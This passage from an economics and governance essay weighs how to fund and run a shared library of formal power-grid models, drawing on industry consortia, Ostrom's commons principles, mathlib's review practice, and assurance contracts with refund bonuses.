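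The earthquake foundation gives seats to public bodies as well as companies. GEM Foundation's *GEM Launches New Public Sponsorship Scheme to Strengthen Public Engagement* (2025) describes a scheme, approved by its board in December 2024, to bring in more public bodies through two paid tiers and one free tier. A grid library that did the same would give votes to regulators and consumer groups, who would suffer if the models were too lenient.

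The oil companies' arrangement may be the best one to copy. The full members operate the equipment and pay when it fails, and each has one representative on the steering committee. Manufacturers can join only as associates, who get feedback on how their equipment performs and direct contact with the full members, according to OREDA's *Associate members*. A grid library could give grid operators most of the votes and let sellers of controllers contribute models and comment on them. The operators would still have some reason to keep certification cheap, but a blackout would cost them far more than the average seller.

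Members can also threaten to leave together. If the nineteen small firms in the example set up their own library, each would gain £2.00 million a year, only £44,000 less than under equal dues with the large firm. They would leave if the large firm's influence cost each of them more than that. An open licence makes the threat credible, because they could take the existing models with them. But the licence also makes it easier for a single firm to leave just to avoid paying dues, so the consortium would have to rely on its other services to keep members.

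### Who may join

Large members may also keep out competitors. If a twenty-first firm joins and spending stays at £21 million, dues fall by £50,000 for each existing member. A member that expects to lose more profit than that to the newcomer, perhaps through a single lost contract, will want to reject it, even if the newcomer would gain millions.

Existing members have considerable power in two of the three consortia. The oil companies decide unanimously what each company pays, and they charge newcomers a "Late Fee", in data and money, for access to earlier results. A late fee is reasonable in principle, because without one each company would wait for others to build the databank before joining. But members could set it high enough to deter a competitor. Being kept out does the most harm when there is no good alternative, and Eisinger and Clavé (2018), in *Offshore & onshore reliability data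 (OREDA®) collection*, advertised the databank partly on the ground that it had "no real good alternatives". Non-members can buy a cheap subscription, which reduces the harm but covers only part of the data.

The earthquake foundation uses a points system to award its free seats. GEM Foundation's *Call for Applications* (2025) offered seats to up to three public bodies from 2026 to 2028. Applicants needed more than 55 points out of 100 to reach the board. Opportunities to work with the foundation counted for 40 points, and contributions such as data or staff counted for 20. Published criteria make it harder to reject a strong applicant without a good reason, but the board can still do so because it makes the final choice and applicants can't appeal. The scoring also gives up to five points to bodies from poorer countries, but a poor applicant may lose that advantage because up to five points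 go to bodies that can pay their own travel costs.

RISC-V's published price list is a stronger protection, because a start-up knows before it applies that membership costs $2,000, but the board can change the fees at any time. A formal model library could add rules that any firm may join at the listed price and that an outside arbitrator hears complaints about refusals.

If a regulator accepted certificates only when they relied on components the consortium had attested, the consortium's members would decide who could sell controllers. The regulator could therefore make its acceptance conditional on open admission and a low price for any firm that needs only the attestations.

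## The case for self-governance by users

Users can also run a shared resource themselves, under rules that they make and enforce. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that groups of farmers, fishers and villagers had done this for generations. A library governed by its users would mainly ask them for work instead of money. Firms would earn reviews of their own models by reviewing other firms' models, much as the oil companies in OREDA contribute failure records as well as money.

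### Ostrom's reply to the tragedy of the commons

In 1968, the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture where anyone may graze cattle. A herder who adds a cow gets all the profit from it and bears only a small part of the damage to the grass, so the herders keep adding cows until they ruin the pasture. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) reports that many scholars concluded that users could not organise themselves and that a government or a private owner had to take control.

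Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University collected case studies of groups that managed their own forests, fisheries and irrigation systems. They hoped to find specific rules that the long-lasting groups had in common, but the rules differed from place to place. The groups did share more general features, which Ostrom set out as eight design principles in *Governing the Commons* (1990).

Ostrom assumed that people make mistakes, care about norms and, like the conditional cooperators in public goods experiments, adjust their behaviour to what others do. Such people will follow a rule if they trust others to follow it too, and the principles describe conditions under which that trust can last.

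Good rules can also persuade a firm that cares only about money. Suppose a firm owes the library some reviewing that costs it c a year. If it doesn't do the work, the other firms notice with probability q and impose a penalty that costs it s. The firm will do the work if

q × s ≥ c

If a firm saves £8,000 by skipping its share of the reviewing, and the other users notice four times out of five, the penalty has to cost the firm at least £10,000 to offset the saving. Putting the firm's submissions at the back of the review queue for a few months might be enough.

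### The eight principles applied to the library

| Ostrom's principle | What it would require of the library |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | A list of the components the library covers, of who may submit changes, and of who may merge them into the official version |
| Rules that fit local conditions, with each user's costs in proportion to their benefits | Stricter review for components that many certificates use, and reviewing duties that grow with a firm's submissions |
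| A say in changing the rules for most people they affect | Votes for firms and grid operators on matters such as how long an old version stays available |
| Monitoring by the users or by people who answer to them | Automated checks on every change, a record of who has done their reviewing, and reviewers whom the users can replace |
| Penalties that start small and grow | A warning for a careless submission, then a lower place in the queue, then loss of the right to submit |
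| Quick, cheap ways to settle conflicts | A small panel that rules on disputed definitions within weeks |
| Outside authorities that respect the users' right to organise | Regulators that don't impose a rival set of models, and competition authorities that let competing firms agree on shared ones |
| Several layers of organisation, for resources that are part of larger systems | Separate teams for generators, lines and batteries, and a central group that decides how the components fit together |

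The principle of proportion helps decide who should pay for the checks that a change triggers. Suppose a firm would gain £30,000 from a more detailed generator model, but forty certificates use the current one and each would cost £2,000 to prove again. If the certificate holders pay for the new proofs, the firm will press for the change even though it costs them £80,000. If the firm has to pay, it will drop the idea or offer its version as an optional extra. Corrections need a different rule, because a firm that had to pay for forty new proofs whenever it reported an error would keep quiet. All the users should share that cost.

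Disputes over definitions may be easier to settle in a formal library than disputes over water. Suppose firm A says a line has failed as soon as its load passes the limit, while firm B counts a failure only when the overload lasts ten minutes. The library can keep both definitions, along with a proof that every failure in firm B's sense is also a failure in firm A's. It follows that

P(failure, firm B's definition) ≤ P(failure, firm A's definition)

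so a certificate that uses the stricter definition also satisfies a customer who prefers the looser one. The panel then only has to choose which definition attestations should use. Two farmers who both want the last of the water have no such solution.

Two forests in Nepal show why it matters whom monitors answer to. Cox and colleagues describe how the users of one forest hired two guards, paid them from household contributions and supervised their work. In the other forest, local authorities paid the guards, the users did not supervise them, and people were starting to take too much timber. This suggests that the library's reviewers should answer to its users. However, villagers suffer if their guards are lax, whereas library users who sell controllers may prefer lenient reviewers. Grid operators should therefore help choose the reviewers.

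### Neglect, pollution and enclosure

One objection is that Ostrom studied resources that people can use up, whereas the text of the models is non-rival. Rationing downloads would only do harm.

*Open Source Software Sustainability* (Yin, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2022) argues that although nobody can overharvest software, free-riding can still cause a tragedy of the commons by leaving a project with too few people to develop and maintain it. The paper calls this "collective inaction", a term from Ostrom and her colleague Charlotte Hess. In *Governing Knowledge Commons* (2014), the legal scholars Brett Frischmann, Michael Madison and Katherine Strandburg add that people must create knowledge before they can share it. The battery model, unlike a stock of fish, exists only if somebody writes it. The rules of a knowledge commons therefore have to encourage contributions as well as protect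 what already exists.

Dulong and LeCrosnier list pollution, degradation, underuse and enclosure as the risks to digital commons. A formal model library could suffer from all of them:

- Careless submissions pollute it by wasting reviewers' time and, if they get through, by spreading errors to every model built on them.
- Models degrade as the real grid changes.
- Firms may underuse a library that they don't trust or can't understand.
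- A company could enclose it by improving the open generator model with private data and selling the result under a closed licence.

Hess and Ostrom (2003) describe a growing body of legal research on enclosure, the struggle to own more of the world's knowledge, and *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (Hess and Ostrom 2007) includes a chapter on countering it. An open licence guarantees that the original generator model stays free, but a company with a closed version may still hire the experts who maintained the original.

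Contributors can overuse a library, even if readers cannot. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) reports that mathlib takes longer to compile as it grows, and that one badly designed definition can slow down proofs in other areas. In one case, reorganising a family of definitions cut the computation needed to build the whole library by 19 per cent. This is close to Hardin's pasture, because a contributor gets the full benefit of a new definition while everyone shares the delay it causes.

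The objection therefore rules out limits on reading the models, but Ostrom's principles can still apply to the review queue and to changes in the library.

### How mathlib governs itself

Mathlib is the best working example of a self-governing library of machine-checked proofs. In *Growing mathlib*, Rothgang (2025) counts 650 contributors, about fifty of whom are recognised reviewers. Twenty-six of the reviewers are also maintainers, who have the final say on changes. Anyone may comment on a proposed change. When a recognised reviewer approves one, an automatic message tells the maintainers, and one of them decides whether to merge it. Of 4,986 changes they merged, 1,659 had a reviewer's approval first.

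Programs called linters check each contribution for common problems before a person reads it. Mathlib has 36 that run while a contributor is writing and 17 that inspect the finished result. Many enforce a detailed style guide, which prevents arguments about layout and lets reviewers focus on design. Others flag proof steps likely to break when the library changes. One prototype warns about subtraction of natural numbers, because Lean gives 3 − 5 as 0. A battery model that made this mistake could never show the battery running short, and a proof checker would not catch the error.

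Contributors who change a definition must repair everything in mathlib that depends on it, since an automated system blocks any change that would break the library. Projects outside mathlib must make their own repairs, but if a contributor renames a theorem, the old name keeps working for several months and produces a warning that gives the new one. A model library could treat renamed components the same way. If a generator model turned out to be wrong, however, the library could not phase it out over months, because every certificate based on it would immediately be unreliable.

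Mathlib also addresses the volunteer's dilemma with a program that assigns each new contribution to a reviewer who knows the subject and has time, so nobody can assume someone else will deal with it. Rothgang says this prevents the "diffusion of responsibility", though a person still has to follow up when the assigned reviewer does nothing.

| Principle | Practice in mathlib | Does mathlib meet it? |
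|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Only maintainers can merge, but anyone can use the library or submit to it | Partly |
| Fit and proportion | The checks suit the work, but contributors don't owe reviews in return for receiving them | Fit yes, proportion no |
| A say in the rules | Anyone can join the discussion, but the maintainers decide | Partly |
| Monitoring | Automated checks, weekly public reports on unfinished repairs, and reviewers who use the library themselves | Yes |
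| Growing penalties | Reviewers can ask for changes or refuse them, and a team enforces a code of conduct, but free-riders face no penalty | Partly |
| Settling conflicts | Public chat and discussion among expert maintainers, but no formal appeal | Mostly |
| Right to organise | Funders leave decisions to the maintainers | Yes |
| Several layers | Contributors, reviewers and specialist maintainers, with separate projects that build on mathlib | Yes |

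Mathlib's main weakness is that contributors don't have to review in proportion to what they submit. A contributor can submit ten changes and review none, and Rothgang says the library has a review bottleneck. If every change needed two reviewers, requiring contributors to do two reviews for each change they submit would produce enough reviews. But mathlib uses review to teach newcomers, who may not be able to judge other people's work, and the rule could drive them away. It would suit companies better, because a company without the right expert could pay for one.

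Donated money has so far left the maintainers in charge. Massot (2025) opened an online thread, *Mathlib initiative announcement discussion*, about the Mathlib Initiative, which Gerko's gift pays for. Johan Commelin, a co-author of *Growing Mathlib*, had promised that the Initiative's staff would help with reviews while the maintainers kept the power to decide. In the thread, Chris Hughes worried that outsiders would miss this distinction because the Initiative would be the only legal entity with "Mathlib" in its name. A grid regulator looking for someone to hold responsible might make the same mistake, and its expectations could gradually shift power to the paid staff.

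Mathlib's record on upkeep is better than the earlier evidence about donors and careers suggests. When its contributors moved the library to a new version of Lean, they left well over 5,000 notes marking places that needed more work. By 2025 only about 1,500 remained. Three people dealt with most of the notes in the first quarter of that year, and two of them give the Lean FRO as their affiliation. So the community identified the work, but paid staff seem to have done much of it.

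### Evidence from forests, fisheries and irrigation

Cox and colleagues tested the principles on studies published after Ostrom's book. They rated 91 studies from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. Theoretical papers averaged only 2.33. Much of the criticism therefore came from papers without new field evidence.

They also coded 77 individual cases, recording whether the group had managed its resource successfully over the long term and whether each principle was present. They split each of three principles into two parts. The table gives the number of successes, calculated from their counts.

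| Feature | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Costs in proportion to benefits | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| A say in the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
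| Growing penalties | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Ways to settle conflicts | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Several layers | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

The results support every principle, though the evidence is weakest for having several layers of governance. It is among the strongest for accountable monitors, contributions in proportion to benefits, and clear boundaries around users. Mathlib has only the first of these three. If the results also apply to model libraries, one that copied mathlib would lack two of the most useful features.

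The numbers probably overstate how much the principles help. Many case studies didn't mention every principle, so the rows cover different sets of cases, and some include very few. Cox and colleagues tested each principle separately, so one could look effective just because it tends to accompany another. Cause and effect can also run the other way. In a study they cite of 95 Indian forests, those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when a forest was already in trouble.

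Some critics also think the principles are too rigid. Herders in the Sahel, for example, share overlapping zones and negotiate access as they need it. Others warn that powerful people can take over a village assembly that is democratic on paper. A library would face the same danger if one firm employed most of the experts.

### Evidence from open-source projects

Charles Schweik and Robert English published the first large test on software as *Internet Success* (2012). They studied SourceForge, a website that hosted more than 260,000 open-source projects in early 2011. Many had no more than two or three participants, according to *Why do some software commons succeed and others fail*. In *Preliminary steps toward a general theory of Internet-based collective-action*, Schweik and English describe three datasets of about 107,000, 174,000 and 1,400 cases, the smallest of which came from a survey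 of developers. Schweik (2013) explains that they wanted to represent ordinary projects as well as famous ones, and to find out why some continued while developers abandoned many others.

According to a review reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Study of Open-Source Software Commons*, open-source projects did better when they had a clear early vision, well-defined goals, software that users valued, and leaders who did some of the work themselves. These findings concern leadership more than rules, which is unsurprising because two programmers don't need a system of penalties. The researchers found that most projects had few formal rules and added more as they grew. A model library with three or four firms could start the same way.

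Research on the Apache Software Foundation is more relevant, because new projects there must show they can govern themselves. The foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, puts new projects in an "incubator". To graduate, a project must make at least two releases that comply with Apache's licence, and the people who can change its code must come from at least three organisations. Projects that don't meet the requirements retire from the programme. The foundation also expects projects to discuss their business in public. *Multi-Ecosystem Modeling of OSS Project Sustainability* (2026) quotes its motto, "If it didn't happen on the mailing list, it didn't happen".

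Yin and colleagues studied 253 incubator projects, of which 204 had graduated and 49 had retired. In an average month, about 13 people took part in a project's email discussions, so these communities were closer in size to a young model library than mathlib is. The researchers trained a language model to find sentences stating rules or norms, and it flagged 313,140 of them in 1.2 million emails. Mentors, established developers and other contributors all wrote more of these sentences in the projects that graduated.

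This fits Ostrom's view that successful groups work hard on their rules, but supports it only weakly. Projects that graduated were larger and their members sent more emails, so those members would have written more sentences about rules even if they cared no more about governance than members of other projects. The language model also made many mistakes in a test, where about a third of the sentences it flagged were not rules and it missed about a third of the real ones.

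*Do We Run How We Say We Run?* (Chakraborti, Atkisson and colleagues, 2023) compared developers' emails from 208 of the projects with 422 official rules on topics such as licensing, voting and releases, to find out which rules mattered. Projects followed the official wording more closely on topics where Apache had written more rules, but they did not spend more time on those topics. Attention to the most heavily regulated topics also did not predict which projects would graduate. Projects were more likely to graduate if they often discussed proposed code changes and closely followed Apache's voting procedures.

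Projects that spent more time on reports to the incubator were less likely to graduate. Chakraborti and colleagues think struggling projects had to report more often, so the reports were probably a symptom of trouble, like the guards in the Indian forests. But paperwork can also do harm. The regular reports were a burden on Apache Gossip, a small project that eventually retired.

These studies suggest that a new model library should spend its limited time on handling changes and making decisions fairly, and add formal reports only when it has the staff to write them. They do not show that adopting Ostrom's principles causes a project to survive.

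### Firms that never join

Under self-governance, volunteers can review a generator model, but somebody still has to pay to validate it against measurements, and the firms that sell controllers may not own any generators to measure.

The hardest problem is a firm that uses the library but never joins its community. Such a firm submits nothing, so a place at the back of the review queue has no effect on it. In the inequality above, s is zero, and the firm will not review other people's work however closely it is monitored. Villages often solve this problem by keeping outsiders away from the fishing grounds, but a library with an open licence has given up that option.

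Each member's share of the work can then become too large. Suppose the shared components need 600 hours of review a year, and a firm will do up to 120 hours in return for having its own models reviewed. If six of the twenty firms join, each does 100 hours. If two of them leave, the remaining four would have to do 150 hours each, so they leave as well and the reviews stop.

Under Mathlib's rule on repairs, whoever updates the library has to fix any contributed model that the update breaks. This gives firms one good reason to join, because a company that keeps its battery model to itself has to make those repairs on its own. The saving could be worth a good deal to a firm with many components, but it is worth nothing to a firm that only downloads other people's.

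Grid operators that belong to the community could put pressure on those firms by requiring anyone who sells them a certified controller to do a fair share of the reviewing or pay someone else to do it. A firm that refused would lose the contract, which would cost it far more than £10,000. The operators would need to act together, because one that dropped the condition might get cheaper bids while still relying on models that other operators' suppliers had reviewed.

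## The case for conditional pledges

A firm may be willing to pay its share but worry that too few others will. It can pledge money on condition that enough others pledge too. In an assurance contract, the organisers keep the pledged money only if the total reaches a stated threshold, and otherwise return it. They can finance a library this way and still leave it open to everyone.

### Twenty pledges of £1.05 million

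In the twenty-firm example, the best level of spending is £21 million a year. Suppose the organisers ask each firm to pledge £1.05 million, and they go ahead only if all twenty agree. If any firm refuses, the large firm spends £2 million by itself, as before. The table shows a small firm's net gain for the year.

| Small firm's choice | All nineteen others pledge | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
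| Pledge | £2.04m | £1.10m |
| Refuse | £1.10m | £1.10m |

If the other nineteen have pledged, a small firm gains £0.94 million by joining them. It cannot free-ride, because if it refuses, no one gets the £21 million library. The large firm has even more to gain. Universal pledging is therefore an equilibrium, meaning no firm can do better by changing only its own choice.

Universal refusal is also an equilibrium, because a firm that pledges alone gets its money back and is no better off. So is any outcome in which two or more firms refuse, because no single firm can get the library funded by changing its decision. With twenty firms, there are more than a million such outcomes. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) adds that pessimism can be self-fulfilling if pledging has even a small cost. A firm that expects the others to refuse won't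 pay a lawyer to draw up a pledge, and without its pledge, the others are right to refuse.

Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) gave a more hopeful analysis, in which people choose how much to pledge and anyone might make a small mistake. Pledging nothing is then less attractive, because a pledge might be the one that completes the total. However, Cason and Zubrickas point out in *Donation-Based Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses* (2019) that this argument rules out the bad equilibria only when people have a single project to support.

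Kickstarter, a website where people raise money for their projects, collects pledges on similar terms. Cason and Zubrickas report that 36 per cent of its 420,650 campaigns had succeeded by October 2018. Of those that failed, 84 per cent had raised no more than a fifth of their target. We would expect this if people hold back when they see others doing so, although many of the projects may just have been unappealing.

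### Adding a refund bonus

Tabarrok's solution was to pay people who had pledged if the threshold was missed. Suppose the organisers promise £50,000 to each firm that pledged, on top of its refund. If another firm refuses, a small firm that pledged now gains £1.15 million, compared with £1.10 million if it had refused too. If all the others pledge, it still gains £0.94 million by joining them. Pledging is its best choice whatever the others do, which economists call a dominant strategy. The same reasoning holds for the large firm. Tabarrok named the arrangement a dominant assurance contract.

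If every firm follows this reasoning, all twenty pledge and the organisers never pay a bonus. Tabarrok compares the promise to a guarantee of bank deposits, which never has to pay out if it prevents a run on the bank. The bonus can be small, as long as it exceeds the cost of making a pledge. In Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), he suggests that private organisers might be able to build bridges, harbours and canals this way.

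This result depends on the library needing every pledge. Suppose the organisers will go ahead with nineteen pledges, or £19.95 million. If the other nineteen firms have pledged, a small firm does better by refusing, just as it would by leaving a consortium whose library stays open. The bonus doesn't change this, because it is paid only if the campaign fails. Tabarrok shows that if no firm leaves its choice to chance, exactly nineteen pay in equilibrium and the library goes ahead. But each firm would like to be the one that doesn't pay, and if two hold out, the campaign fails.

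If all twenty firms must pledge, any one of them can stop the library. A commenter on *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem*, an online essay about these contracts, objects that somebody will always refuse for obscure reasons. If each firm independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, a campaign that needs all twenty pledges fails 64 per cent of the time, while one that needs nineteen fails 26 per cent of the time. The organisers would probably do better to require nineteen pledges and risk one free-rider.

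### Pledges of different sizes

Equal pledges don't reflect the large firm's greater gain. In *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses*, Zubrickas (2014) lets each contributor choose an amount and makes the bonus proportional to it. Certain failure can't be an equilibrium, because any firm could earn a larger bonus by pledging a little more.

Suppose a firm pledges g and the bonus is a share r of its pledge. Let b be the benefit the firm receives if the campaign succeeds, before it pays, less what it would have had without the campaign. The firm prefers success to the bonus only if

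b − g ≥ r × g

so it will pledge at most b/(1 + r). For all the firms together, the combined benefit must be at least 1 + r times the target. If the bonus is too generous, they would rather miss the target and collect the money.

In the twenty-firm example, the combined benefit is £45.8 million and the target is £21 million, so r can be as high as 118 per cent. At that rate the cost can be divided in only one way, with each firm paying in proportion to what it gains. But the organisers would have to risk almost £25 million in bonuses, more than the library costs. A bonus of 5 or 10 per cent is cheaper and still rules out certain failure, though it leaves the firms to work out who pays how much.

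### Experiments with refund bonuses

Cason and Zubrickas (2017) ran the first laboratory test of refund bonuses in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*. Participants pledged at the same time, without seeing each other's pledges, and the bonuses were 25, 50 or 75 per cent of a pledge. Without a bonus, groups of ten reached the target only 20 to 30 per cent of the time. Bonuses raised that rate significantly, but success became less common when the bonus was very high, as the theory predicts.

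Two later experiments were more like a real campaign. Groups of ten students at Purdue University had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each student privately learned what the project was worth to them, between 20 and 100. They could pledge as often as they liked and watch the total rise. If the group reached the target, everyone received their own value, including those who had paid nothing.

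Cason and Zubrickas tested 12 groups in the 2019 experiment. *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) used data from 280 students, 80 of whom had taken part in the earlier study. The table shows how often campaigns succeeded when students could choose between two projects.

| Refund bonus | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 43.5% |
| 10% of the pledge | About 50% | Not tested |
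| 20% of the pledge | 60% | 60.5% |
| 20%, for pledges in the first minute only | Not tested | 67.0% |

When the students in the 2019 experiment had only one project to support, 58 per cent of campaigns succeeded without a bonus, and adding a bonus made no significant difference. This fits Bagnoli and Lipman's analysis. A formal model library would usually compete with other projects for the same firms' money, so the results for two projects are more relevant.

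The 2021 experiment also supports the idea that people give when they see others giving. Without bonuses, campaigns that started slowly rarely recovered. The early bonus brought in 234 of the 300 dollars by the halfway point, compared with about 165 in the other two treatments. Campaigns with the early bonus did not succeed significantly more often than those with the ordinary 20 per cent bonus, but the early bonus cost about 40 per cent less. If the target was 10 per cent above the cost of the project, organisers earned slightly more with the early bonus than with none, even after paying for failed campaigns, but much less with the ordinary bonus.

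These results are encouraging, but the best design still failed a third of the time, even though every project in the experiment was worth well over its cost. Success also became less common as the students gained experience, because they increasingly waited until the last few seconds. Firms would have months to decide and could talk to one another, which should help. But the students earned only about $25 each, and a manager might be more cautious with £1.05 million.

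In August 2026, Tabarrok announced an accessible guide to this research in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer*. The guide also covers an experiment, described in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground*, in which participants owned separate assets and decided whether to sell them. The sale went through only if enough owners agreed, but an owner who held out could earn more than those who sold. In the second half of the sessions, owners who were promised a refund bonus made 35 per cent more sales and met the threshold nearly twice as often. Refund bonuses therefore seem to help even when pledging is not a dominant strategy, as when a library needs only nineteen of the twenty firms.

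### When firms' valuations are private

An equal pledge works best if the organisers know that every firm would gain more than it pays. For a new library, they would have to guess. Tabarrok analysed a contract in which each person's valuation is private, but everyone, including the organisers, knows how likely each possible valuation is. In the case where every valuation between zero and a maximum is equally likely, the organisers raise the most by setting terms that about half the people accept, and the campaign then fails about half the time.

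The expected revenue, after bonuses but before the cost of the good, is

V* × K × P(exactly K people pledge)

where V* is the lowest valuation at which someone pledges and K is the number of pledges required. The probability matters because a person has no reason to ride free when the outcome depends on their own pledge, and it does so for everyone who pledged when exactly K people have.

For twenty firms with valuations between zero and £2 million, the formula gives revenue of about £1.8 million, although the library's total value to them would average £20 million. For a hundred firms, it gives £4.0 million, while the total value would average £100 million. Under Tabarrok's formula, revenue in this case grows only with the square root of the number of people, although he describes it as proportional to that number. In a comment on *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, its author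 gives private valuations as the main reason to doubt that these contracts can raise much money. The exception is when organisers can identify many people who value the good above some minimum.

A library's organisers may be able to set each firm's pledge well below its likely benefit by looking at how many systems the firm sells and what it already spends on modelling. The calculation above assumes that a firm's benefit might be zero, which is unlikely for a company that has to certify a grid controller. The benefit would be harder to estimate for a firm that has not yet decided whether it needs certificates.

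### A first version and its upkeep

Conditional pledges suit the first version of a library because it may have a natural funding threshold. In the version of the twenty-firm example where anything below £10 million is wasted, no firm would fund the library by itself. Twenty pledges of £500,000 would build it, and each small firm would gain £1.90 million after paying. The firms would also believe the organisers' promise to return the money if pledges fell short, since the organisers could build nothing useful with £9 million.

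There is a precedent in software, on a much smaller scale. In 2002, supporters of Blender, a 3D graphics program, raised €100,000 in seven weeks to buy its code and release it under an open licence. They knew exactly what they were buying, because the program already existed and its owners had named a price, whereas backers of a model library would be paying for something that doesn't exist yet.

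Upkeep has no obvious funding threshold. If the annual target is £21 million and firms pledge £19.95 million, the library could still do nearly everything it had planned. Returning the money would hurt the firms far more than going ahead without the last £1.05 million. Each firm can see this, so it may refuse to pledge because it expects the organisers to go ahead anyway. Tabarrok limits his analysis to goods that come in lumps, such as bridges, and goods whose right size people can work out in advance.

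The organisers could divide some of the upkeep into large projects and seek pledges for each. The review of the generator model in the earlier example costs £500,000 and is worth £100,000 to each firm, so twenty pledges of £25,000 would pay for it. But a library also needs many small repairs, and nobody would run a separate campaign for each one.

Another option is to hold a new campaign every year for the whole maintenance budget. The organisers could adjust each firm's pledge as they learned which components it used, and a dissatisfied firm could drop out. But any of the campaigns might fail. If each has a two-thirds chance of success, as in the best experimental design, the chance of five successes in a row is 13 per cent. A five-year pledge, payable in annual instalments, would give reviewers more secure jobs. Firms might accept it if they could cancel when the library missed agreed targets.

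### Who pays the bonus

If nineteen firms pledge and one refuses, the organisers owe £950,000 in bonuses. A foundation or government could guarantee that sum for much less than funding the library would cost. Even if campaigns failed a third of the time, the guarantee would cost at most about £320,000 on average.

Cason and Zubrickas suggest that a crowdfunding website could pay for bonuses by charging successful campaigns more. In their experiment, an extra fee of about 6 per cent would cover a 10 per cent bonus. This works for a website with thousands of campaigns, but a single library can't spread the risk that way.

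If the library's builders pay the refund bonus themselves, offering it can also help firms judge the project's quality. *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2024) compares a refund bonus to a warranty, which costs a company less if its product is good. In the paper's experiment, people with good projects offered bonuses more than twice as often as people with bad ones, and investors backed projects with bonuses at more than three times the rate of projects without. If a foundation pays the bonus, the builders risk nothing by offering it, so firms learn little from it about the project's quality. However, a small team of modellers may not have £950,000 to lose, and could reasonably ask a foundation to cover most of it.

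A refund bonus compensates firms only if the campaign fails, not if it succeeds and the models turn out to be poor. The contract therefore has to state which components the builders will deliver, how precise they must be and who will test them. The organisers can hold the pledged money and release it in stages, for example £3 million when the modelling language works and another £3 million when the generator model passes an independent test. Cason and colleagues cite earlier research that also proposes delaying payment until delivery. The builders would need other money to pay their staff in the meantime, and the tests would be as hard to write as those for an advance market commitment.

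It's not clear how much these difficulties explain the slow adoption of refund bonuses. In 2019, Cason and Zubrickas wrote that no crowdfunding platform yet offered them. *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)* attributes this to ignorance among people who produce public goods, and cites the developers of Matrix, an open standard for chat software, as people who could use refund bonuses. Ignorance may be part of the reason, but a project with no savings also has little to gain from learning about a contract that requires it to risk money.

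### Quadratic funding

The organisers of a pledge campaign have to decide what to build before they ask for money. Quadratic funding, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in *Liberal Radicalism* (2018), uses contributions to find out what people want. Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts* recommends it for that purpose but notes that it needs outside money. If n firms contribute the amounts c₁ to cₙ to a component, the component receives

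F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

and a matching fund pays the difference between F and what the firms gave. Suppose twenty firms each give £10,000 towards a battery model. The square root of 10,000 is 100, so F is 2,000², or £4 million, of which the matching fund pays £3.8 million. If one firm gives £200,000 and the others give nothing, F is £200,000 and the fund adds nothing. The formula therefore favours components that many firms want.

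In theory, quadratic funding leads to the best level of spending if each firm considers only its own costs and benefits. In the twenty-firm example, each small firm would give about £43,000 and the large firm about £390,000, and the library would receive £21 million. But the matching fund would have to supply £19.8 million of that, or 94 per cent. Quadratic funding can help a government or foundation decide which models to support, but it still depends on their money.

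Open-source developers already receive money this way. Gitcoin, a platform that distributes grants, has run rounds of quadratic funding since 2019, mainly for projects connected with the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Donors supply limited matching funds, so a popular project may receive less than the full match under the formula.

Firms can also abuse the formula. A firm that gives £10,000 to its own battery model in its own name receives no match. If it gives £1,000 through each of ten subsidiaries, the model receives £100,000, including £90,000 from the matching fund. A library could prevent this by treating all companies with the same owner as one contributor. It would be harder to stop ten independent firms from agreeing to give £1,000 to each other firm's model, because each gift would look like genuine support.

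## Whether access can be limited without weakening certificates

A consortium can collect dues only if it withholds something that firms want. The simplest thing to withhold is the models, but some customers and regulators would then refuse certificates based on models they couldn't read.

### What secrecy costs

Dalrymple and colleagues want certificates to show that a system meets specifications all parties can audit, so that the parties need little trust in one another. They point out that countries ratified several nuclear treaties partly because each could check what the others were doing. They also want developers to state the assumptions behind a safety claim, so that regulators and the public can challenge those assumptions. Many of them are in the world model, so regulators and the public need to be able to read the model.

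Ammann's remark that a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it" suggests a way to estimate the cost of secrecy. Suppose the consortium in the twenty-firm example hides its models, still spends £21 million a year, and finds that a share a of customers accept its certificates. If a small firm's benefit falls in proportion, its net gain is 3.09a − 1.05 million pounds. It would gain £1.10 million from an open library that only the large firm paid for, so secrecy leaves it better off only if

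3.09a − 1.05 > 1.10

which means that about 70 per cent of customers must accept the certificates. The large firm would come out ahead with only 25 per cent, because it gains so much more from the extra spending. It might therefore push for secrecy that harms the smaller members. If the consortium can keep its models readable and sell other things, each small firm gains £2.04 million and no customer has a new reason to refuse.

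### What a readable library can sell

| What the library withholds | Who would pay | How a firm could avoid paying | Cost in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to use the models commercially | Companies that sell certified systems | Write its own version of the same equations | Moderate |
| New components, for some months | Firms with systems in development | Wait, or get a copy from a member | Low |
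| Error notices, for some months | Firms with live systems | Hear about the error from a member | High |
| Signed attestations | Firms whose customers want someone to hold responsible | Show customers another firm's attestation | Low if the review is public |
| Support | Firms with few modellers | Hire someone else | Low |
| Use of a protected name | Firms whose customers don't read proofs | State which models it used | Low if the name depends on a test |

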